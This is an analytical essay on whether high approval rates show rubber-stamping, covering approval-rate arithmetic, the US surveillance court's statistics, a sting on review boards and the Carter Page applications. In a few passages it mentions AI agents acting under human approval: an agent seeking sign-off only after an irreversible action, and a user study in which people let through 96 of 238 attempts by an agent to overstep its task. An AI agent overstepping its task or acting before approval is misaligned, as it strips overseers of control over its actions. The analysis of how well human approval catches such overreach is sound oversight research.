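# Rubber-stamping in authorization regimes, from the US surveillance court to human sign-off on AI requests

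## What an approval requirement is for, and what its approval rate can show

An authorization regime is a rule under which someone may use a power only after a designated person or body approves a request to use it. Such rules are common. In the United States, police who want to tap a telephone need a judge's order, a company that wants to test a new device on patients needs the consent of a review board, and a doctor who prescribes an expensive drug often has to persuade the insurer to pay for it. An AI system may need a programmer's approval to run a particular command on a computer. The party that wants to use the power is the requester, and the party whose consent it needs is the approver. Many regimes are ex parte, meaning that the approver decides after hearing only the requester's side.

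Critics of these regimes often complain that the approver is a rubber stamp, and they usually cite the approval rate, the share of requests approved. Their best-known target is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules on US intelligence surveillance applications, mostly in secret. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, put its approval rate for 1979 to 2012 at 99.97%, counting applications in final form, and argued that the figure by itself is not evidence of neglect. Clarke is right about that, as a little arithmetic will show, but it doesn't follow that the court was doing its job.

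### What approvers do, and what counts as a rubber stamp

An approver can stop a bad request or improve it by asking questions or narrowing what the requester may do. An approver known for close scrutiny can also deter people from making bad requests. The rules usually mention only the first two functions. For instance, the boards that review medical research in the United States may approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it, as Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. Deterrence is hard to find in the statistics because it happens before the approver sees a request.

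All of this assumes that the request comes before the act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that take actions, points out that if a software agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control over the action.

Here, a bad request is one that the approver should refuse under the regime's own standard. A judge who faithfully applies a lax statute may approve many requests that critics dislike, but those critics are then objecting to the statute.

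Rubber-stamping is approving requests without scrutiny that could have changed the decision. If two reviewers approve the same hundred sound requests, one after reading them carefully and the other without reading them, only the second has rubber-stamped them, although their records look identical. The difference can be tested only by asking what each would have done with a request that failed the standard.

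To test three commercial review boards, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, invented a medical device company, a researcher with forged credentials and a dangerous study. The study called for surgeons to pour a litre of a made-up product into women's abdomens after operations. One board, Coast IRB, approved it by seven votes to none. *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's printed record of a March 2009 hearing, includes the subcommittee chairman's account of the approval. A doctor on the board asked whether the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the product, as the papers claimed, but nobody checked. The doctor then told colleagues by e-mail that a missing clearance "won't affect my recommendation", and the board's chair, who relied on that recommendation,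 voted yes without having read the full protocol. The board reviewed the study and one member asked the right question, but no answer to it could have changed the vote.

### The arithmetic of an approval rate

Let *p* be the share of bad requests among those submitted. Let *c* be the catch rate, the fraction of bad requests that the approver refuses or has corrected, and let *f* be the share of good requests that the approver wrongly refuses. Then *pc* of all requests are bad and caught, (1 − *p*)*f* are good and refused anyway, and everything else goes through:

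approval rate = 1 − [*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

This counts requests as first submitted, so a bad request that the approver corrects is a catch even if the corrected version later passes. Published figures often count requests in their final form, which records corrected requests as approvals and raises the approval rate. The difference can be large. Clarke cites a three-month period in 2013 in which 24.4% of matters before the FISC changed in substance before a decision.

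In the simplest case, the approver never refuses a good request (*f* = 0). Suppose that 2% of requests are bad and the approver catches all of them. Out of 1,000 requests, the approver stops 20 and approves 980, an approval rate of 98%. Now suppose that 20% are bad and the approver catches one in ten. Out of 1,000 requests, 200 are bad, and the approver stops 20 of them and again approves 980. A perfect check and a nearly useless one therefore have the same approval rate, even though the 980 approvals include no bad requests in the first case and 180 in the second.

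For anyone the power might hurt, the number that matters is the share of approvals that are bad, about 18% in that second case. In general, this share is *p*(1 − *c*) divided by the approval rate. In medical testing, the equivalent is one minus what *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls the negative predictive value, the chance that someone who tests negative is healthy.

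The approval formula has the same form as the one epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. A refusal corresponds to a positive result, *c* to the test's sensitivity (its chance of detecting a true case) and *f* to its rate of false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* shows how to solve the equation for the true share of cases if the test's accuracy is already known. For most approvers nobody knows *c* or *f*, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

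The same paper points out that even perfect knowledge of a test would not help if the test came out positive equally often for the sick and the healthy. The bureaucratic equivalent is an official who turns down every fiftieth application regardless of its content, and so approves 98% whatever the value of *p*. Neither a few refusals nor a complete absence of them can therefore prove whether an official scrutinized the applications.

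The approval rate does give a little information. If *f* is zero, the refusal rate equals *pc*, which cannot exceed *p* or *c* because both are fractions. An approver who refuses 40% of requests must therefore be catching at least 40% of the bad ones, which is useful to know, but a 2% refusal rate shows only that the approver catches at least 2% of them. Approval rates close to 100%, the ones that cause the scandal, are the least informative.

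### Requests that nobody makes

The worked example treated the share of bad requests as a given. In practice, requesters choose what to submit, partly by guessing what the approver will do. Clarke's defence of the FISC rests mainly on this point. Applications take time and put the requester's reputation at risk, and government lawyers who have filed thousands of them know how the judges rule, especially since the judges indicate their view before an application becomes final. A party with a losing case in an ordinary lawsuit can settle, but an ex parte requester has nothing to settle and so doesn't file. Lin (2015), in *On the FISA Court and "Rubber Stamping"*, adds a personal motive, based on a guess about how organizations work. An official's performance review probably considers how their applications fared, so nobody wants many refusals on file.

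A small model shows how far this can go. It is an illustration only, since nobody has measured its quantities for a real court or board. A requester holds a request that it knows to be bad. If the approver lets it through, the requester gains *G*. If the approver refuses, the requester loses *L*, in wasted work, embarrassment or lost trust. Not filing brings nothing either way. Filing pays on average when (1 − *c*)*G* is greater than *cL*, which rearranges to

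*c* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

If a refusal hurts a requester as much as an approval helps, requesters stop submitting bad requests once the approver catches more than half of them. If a refusal hurts nine times as much as an approval helps, a catch rate just above 10% is enough.

The effect on the approval rate is odd. Take 1,000 possible requests, 200 of them bad, with *L* equal to *G* and no wrongful refusals:

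| Catch rate | Requests submitted | Requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 200 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 150 |
| 45% | 1,000 | 90 | 91% | 110 |
| 60% | 800 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

An approver who reads nothing and an approver who reads well both end up at 100%, and the mediocre ones in between have the more respectable-looking refusals. (Real requesters differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so the jump between the last two rows would be a slope.)

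The model is a simplified version of what game theorists call an inspection game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the standard form, in which a person gains by breaking a rule unnoticed but pays a fine if caught, and an inspector may not look, or may look and miss the violation. An approver's catch rate likewise depends on both the chance of really looking and the chance of noticing. If deterrence works and bad requests stop coming, careful reading turns up nothing, and an approver who then starts to skim brings *c* back under the threshold. In theory, the solution is to commit to checks in advance. In the games that *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses, an inspector who can make such a commitment keeps the other side acting legally for as long as any inspections remain.

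Clarke supports the theory with evidence that other ex parte regimes have similarly high approval rates. US courts approved 99.93% of 50,419 wiretap requests in ordinary criminal cases between 1968 and 2012, and 760 of 763 applications for search warrants with delayed notice in the year to September 2008, both counted by final outcome. These figures fit the theory, but they would fit equally well if judges rubber-stamped wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants too, an objection that Clarke calls credible.

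Better evidence comes from cases where a check was removed or applied only to some people. When the United States raised the size threshold above which companies must give advance notice of a merger, investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost nothing and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, attributes nearly all of the rise to firms responding to the lighter scrutiny. The approval rate for mergers that firms did notify could not have shown this effect.

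In *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy*, Brot, Burn and colleagues (2024) used the fact that Medicare, the US public insurance for the elderly, assigns many low-income patients to drug plans at random. Where a plan required the insurer's prior approval for a drug, use of the drug was 26.9% lower. Brot and colleagues say the form reduces use in two ways: it gives the insurer facts about the patient on which to base a refusal, and the work of filling it in discourages doctors who don't think the drug is worth the trouble. But a tedious form can deter good requests as easily as bad ones. About half of the deterred use moved to another drug of the same class and the rest to no drug, and the estimates of the effect on patients' health were too imprecise to settle anything. An approval requirement can therefore deter many requests without anyone knowing whether they were the right ones to deter.

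Deterrence fails when *L* is close to zero, because the threshold then approaches 100% and a bad request is worth trying on any imperfect approver. Requesters can also try repeatedly. With a catch rate of 90%, a bad request has a 41% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts. Researchers do this when they take a rejected study to one institutional review board (IRB) after another, a practice called IRB shopping. The subcommittee chairman said at the 2009 hearing that the federal government had considered in 2002 making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions, but dropped the idea in 2006 on the ground that shopping either did not happen or was not serious enough to need a rule.

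It also fails when the requester doesn't know that its request is bad. A careless official or an over-optimistic scientist makes no calculation about *G* and *L*, and argues sincerely for a mistaken request, which arrives along with the sound ones. Requesters also differ in how much they can find out before they apply. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* models a firm that can run tests before applying to a regulator who knows less than it does. When the testing period is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for firms that can test cheaply, usually the large ones, and wrongful refusals fall mainly on small firms. When the period is long, the pattern reverses. A single approval rate for all requesters averages over these differences.

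### Evidence that can tell the difference

Since refusals settle so little, defenders of the FISC tend to point to changes made before approval. Lin thought this was the figure to look at. *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports that a former chief judge of the court made the same argument in March 2026, saying that its judges frequently make agencies modify their requests. Changes are evidence of review, because an approver who reads nothing asks for none, but their content matters more than their number. Coast IRB asked for minor edits to the GAO's fake study before approving it, and those edits did not remove the danger to the patients.

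An approval that comes faster than anyone could read the request shows that nobody read it, but a slow approval doesn't show that somebody did, because the request may have spent the week in a queue. Coast's practice was to vote within 48 hours of receiving a protocol, which is quick but leaves time to read it. What happened five months after the vote was more damaging. When the committee began asking for documents, Coast's staff needed seconds to see that the device was not real and four to five hours to establish that the whole study was a sham. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act subject to human approval, lists the delay before approval as evidence alongside the rates of edits and rejections and the quality of a sample of reviews.

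A planted test request measures the catch rate directly. The tester knows that the request is bad, so *p* is 100% and the approval rate is 1 − *c*. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, published in 2026, reports a user study in which people had to approve an AI agent's actions one by one. They let through 96 of the 238 prompts in which the agent was overstepping its task, a catch rate of about 60%. The GAO's test was far smaller, and Coast's chief executive complained that the investigators might have tried 40 or 50 boards. His complaint was fair as far as the industry is concerned, since they had picked three boards with light paperwork. One approval can't establish a single board's catch rate either, because a board that catches nine in ten bad studies will still approve one in ten. But the test did reveal a catch that no official count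 would have shown. One of the other two boards asked for the results of the animal tests that the study mentioned, and the investigators, who had none, gave up, so the board need not have recorded a refusal.

A congressman at the hearing read from Coast's records that the company had approved 356 of 356 proposals in five years. The chief executive disputed the number and thought it might come from the company's audits. He said Coast had done about 50 to 60 audits in the past three years and had overturned the original approval in some of them.

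An after-the-fact audit of this kind checks approved requests against the underlying evidence to find bad ones that got through. Combined with the number of refusals, the results can be used to estimate the catch rate, the share of bad requests that the approver refused. The approver in the earlier example refused 20 requests and approved 980. Assuming that all the refusals were correct, if auditors find that about 18% of a random sample of the approvals were bad, then about 180 bad requests passed and the approver caught 20 out of 200, a catch rate of 10%. If the auditors find none, the catch rate is close to 100%. The auditors need evidence that the requester did not select. If they only reread the application, they will lack any fact that the requester left out, just as the approver did.

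## The approval statistics of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the FISC in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) to require federal agencies to get a judge's order before wiretapping people in the United States for intelligence purposes. The court later gained authority over physical searches. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges from the federal district courts for terms of up to seven years, and they take weekly turns on duty in Washington. Two government offices publish statistics on the court's decisions, and their figures differ because they count applications at different stages. One counts applications in their final form and reports that the court approved every wiretap application in 2025. The other counts applications as proposed and reports that the court changed or refused almost four in ten that year.

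### From proposal to order

Before authorizing a wiretap, a judge of the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy. The judge must also find probable cause that the foreign power or its agent is using, or about to use, each "facility" the government wants to monitor, such as a telephone line (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2025). In an ordinary criminal wiretap, the probable cause concerns a crime. The judge also reviews the minimization procedures, which limit what an agency may keep and share about Americans.

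Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the procedure in letters to Congress. Except in emergencies, the Justice Department's lawyers send the court a proposed application at least seven days before they want a ruling. The proposal is nearly finished but lacks the signatures of senior officials. A staff attorney at the court checks it against the statute, often telephones the department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge reads both documents and reaches a preliminary view, which might be to approve without a hearing, to attach conditions or to ask for more facts. The staff attorney passes this view to the department's lawyers, who can then add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing, proceed with the original text or withdraw. If they go ahead, they file a signed final application, usually knowing by then how the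 judge will rule on it.

An approver who hears only one side can question only that side, and a careful approver would do so often. Frequent contact between the court and the government is therefore consistent with careful review, though some observers found it suspicious in itself. Texas Public Radio (2013) remarked that the court could look as if it worked "hand in glove" with the government, since its legal staff might meet the department's lawyers two or three times a week. The danger in this contact is that the lawyers learn which wording satisfies a judge, and can then make an application read better without strengthening the case behind it.

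### Two counts for 2025

The Department of Justice (2026) published two counts of applications to the court in its annual report to Congress, dated 29 April. The department's own count covers only final applications. The other count, by the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's administrative agency, is based on proposed applications, so it includes those the government dropped after learning that the judge would refuse them.

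| Surveillance and search applications, 2025 | Justice Department (final) | Administrative Office (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 254, of which 250 for electronic surveillance | 257 |
| Approved as submitted | 242 of 250 (96.8%) | 157 (61.1%) |
| Approved with changes to the order | 8 of 250 (3.2%) | 82 (31.9%) |
| Denied in part | none reported | 15 (5.8%) |
| Denied in full | none reported | 3 (1.2%) |

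The approval rate is therefore 100% on the department's count. On the Administrative Office's count, it is 98.8% if approvals with changes or for only part of a request are included, and 61.1% if they aren't.

The two totals differ by three, which is also the number of full denials. The reason may be that the government heard that a judge would refuse three proposals and never filed them in final form. The larger gap, between 8 changed orders and 82, exists because most changes come before the final filing. The department's lawyers put the judge's changes into the final text, and the judge then approves it "unmodified". If both offices mean the same thing by a change, at least 70 of the 82 must have come at the earlier stage, even if the judges also altered all four of the applications that sought only a physical search.

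The two counts also differ on requests for certain business records. The government made three such requests in 2025. The court modified none of them by the department's count and all three by the Administrative Office's.

### Refusals before and after 2015

Until 2015, the public had only the count of final applications. Clarke's 99.97% approval rate came from 33,900 requests and eleven denials. *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Court Orders 1979-2022*, a year-by-year table from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group in Washington, lists no denials before 2003. The court also rarely made changes. In 1980 it modified one order, to authorize an activity for which the government hadn't asked permission. When judges imposed conditions on two applications in 2002, the government appealed, and the higher FISA court told the judges to grant the applications as submitted.

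The old figures also left out most of the changes. In 2013, according to EPIC, the court modified 34 of 1,588 applications, or about 2%. The 24.4% that Clarke cites for July to September of that year comes from Walton, who counted the matters that changed in substance after the court asked questions or took action. He excluded typing corrections. He also warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be a judgment call.

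Techdirt's *FISA Court Argues To Senate That It's Not A Rubber Stamp* (2013) objected that by 1 July the judges knew they were under scrutiny. Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance had begun the month before, so the court might have been stricter than usual. Walton had said he had every reason to think the quarter was typical. Later figures partly support him: in each year from 2016 to 2024, the judges modified between 21% and 26% of surveillance and search applications. But the court was under scrutiny in those years too, and nobody can now recover a comparable rate for the years before the leaks.

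These later figures are available because the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015 requires the Administrative Office to publish how many applications the court receives, grants, modifies and denies. The percentages below come from EPIC's figures for 2016 to 2023 and the official reports for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part or in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
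| 2016 | 1,485 | 77% | 21% | 2% |
| 2017 | 1,372 | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| 2019 | 863 | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 2020 | 489 | 68% | 25% | 7% |
| 2021 | 391 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 2022 | 358 | 70% | 24% | 6% |
| 2023 | 363 | 74% | 21% | 4% |
| 2024 | 308 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 2025 | 257 | 61% | 32% | 7% |

The change in counting method soon caused confusion. In April 2018 The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court had rejected a record number of applications in 2017, with 26 denied in full and 50 in part, against 21 in all the years before Donald Trump took office. emptywheel's *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on a national security blog, pointed out that the new method was only two and a half years old. The Justice Department's count, the only one with a long history, showed no denials of final applications in 2017.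 The claim of a record was therefore unfounded, but under the new method full denials of surveillance and search applications rose from 8 in 2016 to 24 in 2017, while the number of applications fell.

The department's count has since become even less informative. In 2017 it included 154 modified applications, about 44% of the number in the courts' count, and by 2025 that share was about a tenth. Apparently the department and the court now settle more of the changes before the final filing.

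Swift reported that James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the court, said in March 2026 that judges require changes to about 20% of applications. He was using the courts' way of counting, by which the court changed or refused 39% of applications in 2025. Part of the difference is that the 39% includes denials, while Boasberg was describing only modifications. The rest is due to timing, because he served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and spoke a month before the Justice Department sent Congress the 2025 figures. His 20% is close to the 2024 figure of 21% and slightly low for most of his years on the court.

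The rise from 2024 to 2025 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance if the judges decided each application separately. They may not have, because a judge's objection to one standard clause might change dozens of orders at once. The department does not explain the rise, and the figures would look the same whether the judges had become stricter or the proposals had become worse.

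The number of applications, which fell by more than four-fifths between 2016 and 2025, is even harder to interpret. Closer scrutiny may have deterred some requests, but agencies may also have found other legal routes to the same information. The blog emptywheel observed in 2018 that the government sometimes moves its wiretapping elsewhere when the court rejects a practice.

### What a modification amounts to

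The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified if the court's review led to a substantive change in the order that the government proposed. Its report for 2024 gives as examples a new reporting requirement, a different description of the target or the facility, altered minimization procedures and a shorter duration. The annual total counts all such changes equally, so removing a wrong telephone number, which may spare an innocent person a wiretap, counts the same as requiring an extra progress report while letting the surveillance go ahead as planned.

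The count also omits some of the court's most useful work. Boasberg said that judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer. If the department answers by adding facts to the application without changing the proposed order, the Administrative Office does not record a modification. Walton's 24.4% included such changes to the information, so it isn't strictly comparable with the later percentages. The office lists partial denials in a separate column. In these, the judge approves some targets, places or methods and refuses others.

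Stephen Vladeck, a law professor, told CIO, a technology magazine, that Walton's figure was "practically useless" without knowing more about what the court was demanding. He doubted that the court's pushback was as forceful as it should be. The annual reports have since added definitions and many more numbers, but they still do not break down the court's demands by seriousness.

On the old count, which normally missed most changes, the court modified 200 of 212 applications for business records in 2012, 141 of 178 in 2013, and only 4 of 170 in 2014. Judges probably attached a standard condition to a whole class of orders and later no longer needed to, because individual defects are unlikely to have fallen from 94% of requests to 2% in two years. Such a condition may protect people well, but applying it to 200 orders takes only one decision.

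These uncertainties limit what we can infer from the 2025 figures about the share of bad requests. If every modification and denial corrected a request that failed the legal standard, at least 39% of the proposals were bad. If only the denials did, the minimum is 7%. The 39% figure is surely too high an estimate of what the judges caught, because a judge can add a reporting duty to a lawful request. The 7% figure may be too low, because modifications can also repair legal defects.

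### Clarke's defence and the newer figures

People of some standing have made the rubber-stamp charge. Walter Mondale, a former US vice-president, made it with Stein and Fisher in the title of *No Longer a Neutral Magistrate* (2016). Laura Donohue, a law professor whom Clarke quotes, told the Senate in 2013 that the court's approval rate raised a serious question about whether it was performing its intended function. Theodore Ruger, a legal scholar cited in Clarke's notes, called the government's success rate "unparalleled in any other American court".

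Ruger was wrong about that. Walton pointed out that judges turned down only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012, a refusal rate of 0.04%. EPIC's table shows the same rate for the FISC in those years, with three refusals in 8,387 applications. As Clarke argued, anyone who calls the FISC a rubber stamp because of its approval rate must therefore say the same of the criminal courts.

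Equal approval rates don't make criminal wiretaps and FISA surveillance equally safe. Clarke acknowledges in a footnote that evidence from a criminal wiretap usually comes up at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it, and that FISA surveillance has no such check. Police can lose a case because of a bad wiretap even after a judge approves it, so they have more reason than intelligence officers to avoid applying for one.

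Clarke's own comparisons give some support to his selection argument, that government lawyers avoid filing requests they expect to lose, though he makes little of the contrast. In Connecticut, judges granted 90% of one-sided requests for restraining orders in domestic abuse cases between 2009 and 2013. The US patent office had granted 92% of 12,874 requests to re-examine a patent. Clarke cites both figures as further examples of lopsided results. Yet a refusal rate of one in ten is about three hundred times the FISC's, which was one in 3,000. People who ask for a restraining order have mostly never done so before, and they can't telephone the judge's staff for a preview. Experience and advance notice are what selection needs, and where they are missing, refusals are common. (The comparison is loose, because the other side can contest these decisions later.)

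However, the figures for proposed applications show that selection is only part of the explanation. In 2025, after more than four decades of practice, the government still proposed 18 applications that the court refused in whole or in part, and another 82 whose orders the court changed. The government may propose such applications because a refusal at this stage does it little harm. Its lawyers have to do more work, but they avoid a formal denial with written reasons and can usually repair the text within days. In the earlier model, *L* is small at this stage and large at the next. Much of the sorting that Clarke credited to the lawyers' foresight happens through the court's objections to proposals.

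Clarke recognized that this preview matters. He suggested that without it, lawyers might file a request with an 80% or 90% chance of success and sometimes lose, whereas the preview lets them know almost for certain what will happen to each final application. As a fallback, he argued that even if the court would have rejected every request it altered in Walton's three-month period, it would still have approved more than 75% unchanged. The 2025 figures would put that share at about 60%, and few people would call an approver with that record a rubber stamp.

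James Carr, a former judge of the court, instead argued that it approves so many requests because FISA's standard of probable cause is low. Clarke answered that criminal wiretaps face a higher standard and are approved just as often. That is a fair reply if Carr meant to explain the approval rate. If requesters adjust to whatever standard they face, approval rates will be close to 100% under a strict law or a lax one, and the laxity will show only in which requests the court approves.

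Some of the most serious criticism of the court has been of this kind. In 2013 the public learned that the judges had been authorizing the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. Walton wrote that they spent more time on those applications and reviewed them more closely than ordinary ones. He may well have been right, but the judges still approved a programme that many people thought unlawful, and a modification rate of 24% is not evidence that it was lawful.

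The evidence suggests that the court's scrutiny can change the outcome of a request, since its judges denied parts of 15 applications in 2025. These statistics don't measure how many bad requests the judges miss, because the judges work from the government's account of the facts, and errors in that account, such as those in the Carter Page applications, aren't counted.

### The refusals of 2025 and the outside advisers

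Two refusals from early 2025 are public in some detail. In January the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. According to ODNI, which released a redacted opinion on 11 July, the government had failed to show probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the facilities or places it wanted to monitor. This is one of the basic tests for any FISA wiretap.

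This refusal may not be among the three full denials in the 2025 table. The Administrative Office counted one application for electronic surveillance as pending at the end of 2024, and the court decided it in 2025. That application may have been the FBI's request, although neither ODNI nor the Justice Department links the two.

The government had won an earlier dispute over the word "facilities". According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the FBI submitted a draft application in December 2018, the court heard from outside advisers, and it granted the request in March 2020 in an opinion that reinterpreted the term. The review took about fifteen months, compared with about a week for a routine application.

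The second refusal, on 20 February 2025, concerned a certification under Section 702 of FISA. Under this section, the court approves categories of intelligence and the rules for collecting it, and the agencies then choose individual foreign targets abroad without a separate order for each. Congress had added drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence in April 2024, and the government wanted a new certification to use the change. The court found most of the package lawful, as ODNI (2025) explained when it released the opinions in August. However, it objected that the National Security Agency's and CIA's rules for keeping and searching the data did not apply the law's stricter necessity test for information about Americans. The government rewrote the rules, and the court approved the certification on 9 April.

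The February decision is a catch, as this report uses the term, because the judge identified a specific legal defect and the government corrected it before collection began. The catch was narrow, and the counternarcotics programme went ahead. The decision is not among the 257 applications because the Administrative Office reports certifications separately.

In the January case, an amicus curiae, an outside lawyer who advises the judges, helped the court. The law requires the court to appoint one when an application presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the court finds that doing so is not appropriate. An April 2024 amendment extended this duty to Section 702 certifications, for which the court may also decline to appoint one if doing so would cause undue delay.

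The FISC and its appeal court rarely appoint advisers. In 2024 they made seven appointments, involving five people, and never found that an appointment would be inappropriate. The FISC received 352 applications of all kinds that year, not counting the Section 702 certifications. Since the Administrative Office counts each adviser separately even when several work on the same case, the seven appointments may cover fewer than seven cases. With numbers this small, a single error matters, and Mauskopf (2021), then the office's director, had to tell Congress that the report for 2020 had missed an appointment. Clarke predicted in 2014 that an occasional adversary in the most significant cases would leave the approval rate for routine requests largely unchanged, and he was right as measured by the count of final applications.

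The prospect of an amicus can affect an application before the court appoints one. In 2017, according to emptywheel, the government withdrew or changed three applications after the court said that it would appoint an amicus. The government may have decided that the applications were weak, or it may have preferred to give up a request rather than risk a ruling that would bind it in later cases. The Administrative Office now reports such withdrawals and changes, and found none in 2024.

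## The Carter Page applications: when the approver sees only the requester's account

Between October 2016 and June 2017, the government applied to the FISC four times to surveil Carter Page, who had advised Donald Trump's presidential campaign, as a suspected agent of Russia. A different judge approved each application, and all four appear in the court's statistics as ordinary approvals. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), which drew on more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 witnesses, found at least 17 significant errors or omissions that the judges hadn't known about.

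### What the applications left out

The FBI had been investigating possible links between the Trump campaign and Russia since July 2016. In August the investigators discussed a wiretap on Page, and government lawyers told them they needed more evidence for probable cause. On 19 September the investigators received reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a Washington research firm had hired to look into Trump and Russia. They went back to the lawyers the same day. Steele's reports described Page as a go-between in a conspiracy between the campaign and Russia. Steele had no first-hand knowledge of this and relied on one main source, who gathered information from other people. The FBI never corroborated the specific allegations against Page.

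Each application needed the approval of a senior Justice Department official. Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, approved the first in October 2016 and the first renewal in January 2017. Dana Boente, then acting attorney general, approved the April renewal, and Rod Rosenstein, Yates's successor, approved the June renewal. James Comey, the FBI's director, certified the first application.

The Inspector General counted seven significant errors in the first application. The renewals repeated all seven and added ten more. Five of the first seven were omissions. Page had been an approved "operational contact" of another US agency from 2008 to 2013, and had told that agency about his dealings with a Russian intelligence officer. The application cited his contacts with the same officer as evidence against him without mentioning that he had reported them. It also omitted Page's recorded statement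 to an FBI informant that he had never met or spoken to Paul Manafort, the campaign manager for whom he was supposedly the go-between.

The other two errors were misstatements. One was that Steele's earlier reporting had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The FBI agent who handled Steele said that most of it was uncorroborated and none of it had been used in a criminal proceeding.

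One of the most serious errors in the renewals concerned Steele's main source, whom the FBI had by then interviewed. The source's account contradicted key allegations in Steele's reports. The second and third renewals stated only that the FBI had met the source to further corroborate the reports and had found the source "truthful and cooperative". This wording suggested that the source had supported Steele's reports. In July 2018 the Justice Department, still unaware of the contradictions, cited the interview to the court as corroboration.

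The Inspector General found no evidence that political bias influenced the decision to seek surveillance or that the case agents intentionally committed misconduct. But he also received no satisfactory explanation for the missing facts. Some agents said they had not thought those facts significant, and he suspected that they had weighed the evidence themselves instead of leaving that to the court.

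### Who could have noticed

The FBI supervisor who checked the application against its supporting documents had the first chance to catch the error. The application said that Steele had not given his information directly to the press, on the premise that he had shared it only with the FBI and his client. Anyone who compared that statement with the file could have seen that the premise was false, because a document there showed that he had also shared the information with the State Department.

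Steele's handling agent should have had the second chance to object. FBI rules required the team to show him its description of Steele's record, but the team didn't. He said later that he would not have approved the description.

In late September 2016, the Justice Department lawyer who drafted the application asked whether Page had ever had a relationship with the other agency. The case agent answered that the relationship was "dated" and "outside scope", and placed it in Page's years in Moscow, between 2004 and 2007. But the other agency had given the FBI the correct dates the month before.

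At least seven senior officials then read the application, far more than usual. One of them, Stuart Evans, worried that someone connected with Hillary Clinton or her party had hired Steele. He kept asking, and the application gained a footnote about the likely political purpose of the research. FBI leaders considered his concern but still wanted to go ahead, and the department accepted their decision. Evans was questioning the weakest part of the case, but he lacked facts that would have made his objection much stronger, such as Steele's own statement to the FBI that one of his key sub-sources was a "boaster".

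The last chance to correct the applications came in June 2017. Page had told journalists that he had helped US agencies, and the FBI supervisor who was to swear to the final renewal wanted a definitive answer on whether he had been a source. An FBI lawyer asked a liaison officer at the other agency. The officer replied by email, from memory, that Page had, or used to have, a relationship with the agency, and pointed the lawyer to the information sent in August 2016. The FBI lawyer forwarded this reply, without the questions, to a Justice Department lawyer, who wrote back that there was "no need to carry it any further". The FBI lawyer then inserted the words "not a source" into the officer's email and sent the altered version to the supervisor, who relied on it and signed.

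A lawyer outside the FBI had the genuine email but dropped the matter, while the supervisor who had insisted on an answer received a forged version. The judges had even less information. If a judge had asked about Page's past, the question would have gone back to the same FBI staff.

Review by four judges gave little protection because all four worked from an account with the same facts missing. If each judge independently caught half of all bad requests, only one in sixteen would get past all four, but here their decisions weren't independent. Extra readers can catch a weak argument or an inconsistency on the page, but they can't notice an omission unless one of them has another source of information.

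The Inspector General declined to speculate about how the officials and judges would have decided if they had known the full facts. Evans said that if his office had known about the contradictions in the main source's account, the discussion might have included dropping the renewal. The department later concluded that errors in at least two of the four applications had led to surveillance without enough evidence for probable cause. Those two applications fell short of the court's own standard, and the judges approved both, though nothing suggests that they failed to read them.

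### A file for every fact

The FBI already had a system for preventing factual errors. In November 2000 the court had complained about mistakes in 75 counterterrorism applications, and the following April the FBI introduced what became known as the Woods Procedures, meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) sets out how they fit into the preparation of an application:

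1. The case agent writes a request with the facts that are supposed to show probable cause. Supervisors and lawyers at the FBI approve it, and a Justice Department lawyer turns it into an application.
2. The agent compiles a Woods File, which must contain a document to support every factual statement in the application. It must also contain the results of database searches for past criminal investigations of the target and for any past relationship between the target and the FBI.
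3. If the application relies on an informant, the agent checks the description of the informant's reliability with the informant's handler.
4. The agent signs a form confirming that the file supports each statement. A supervisor reviews the file and signs the same form.
5. A manager at headquarters verifies any facts that only headquarters can check, under penalty of perjury.

A renewal requires the agent to recheck every repeated statement. Until July 2021, the headquarters manager also swore to the court that the application was true. This manager usually did not know the case in detail and relied on the signatures from the field office, which were based on the agent's file.

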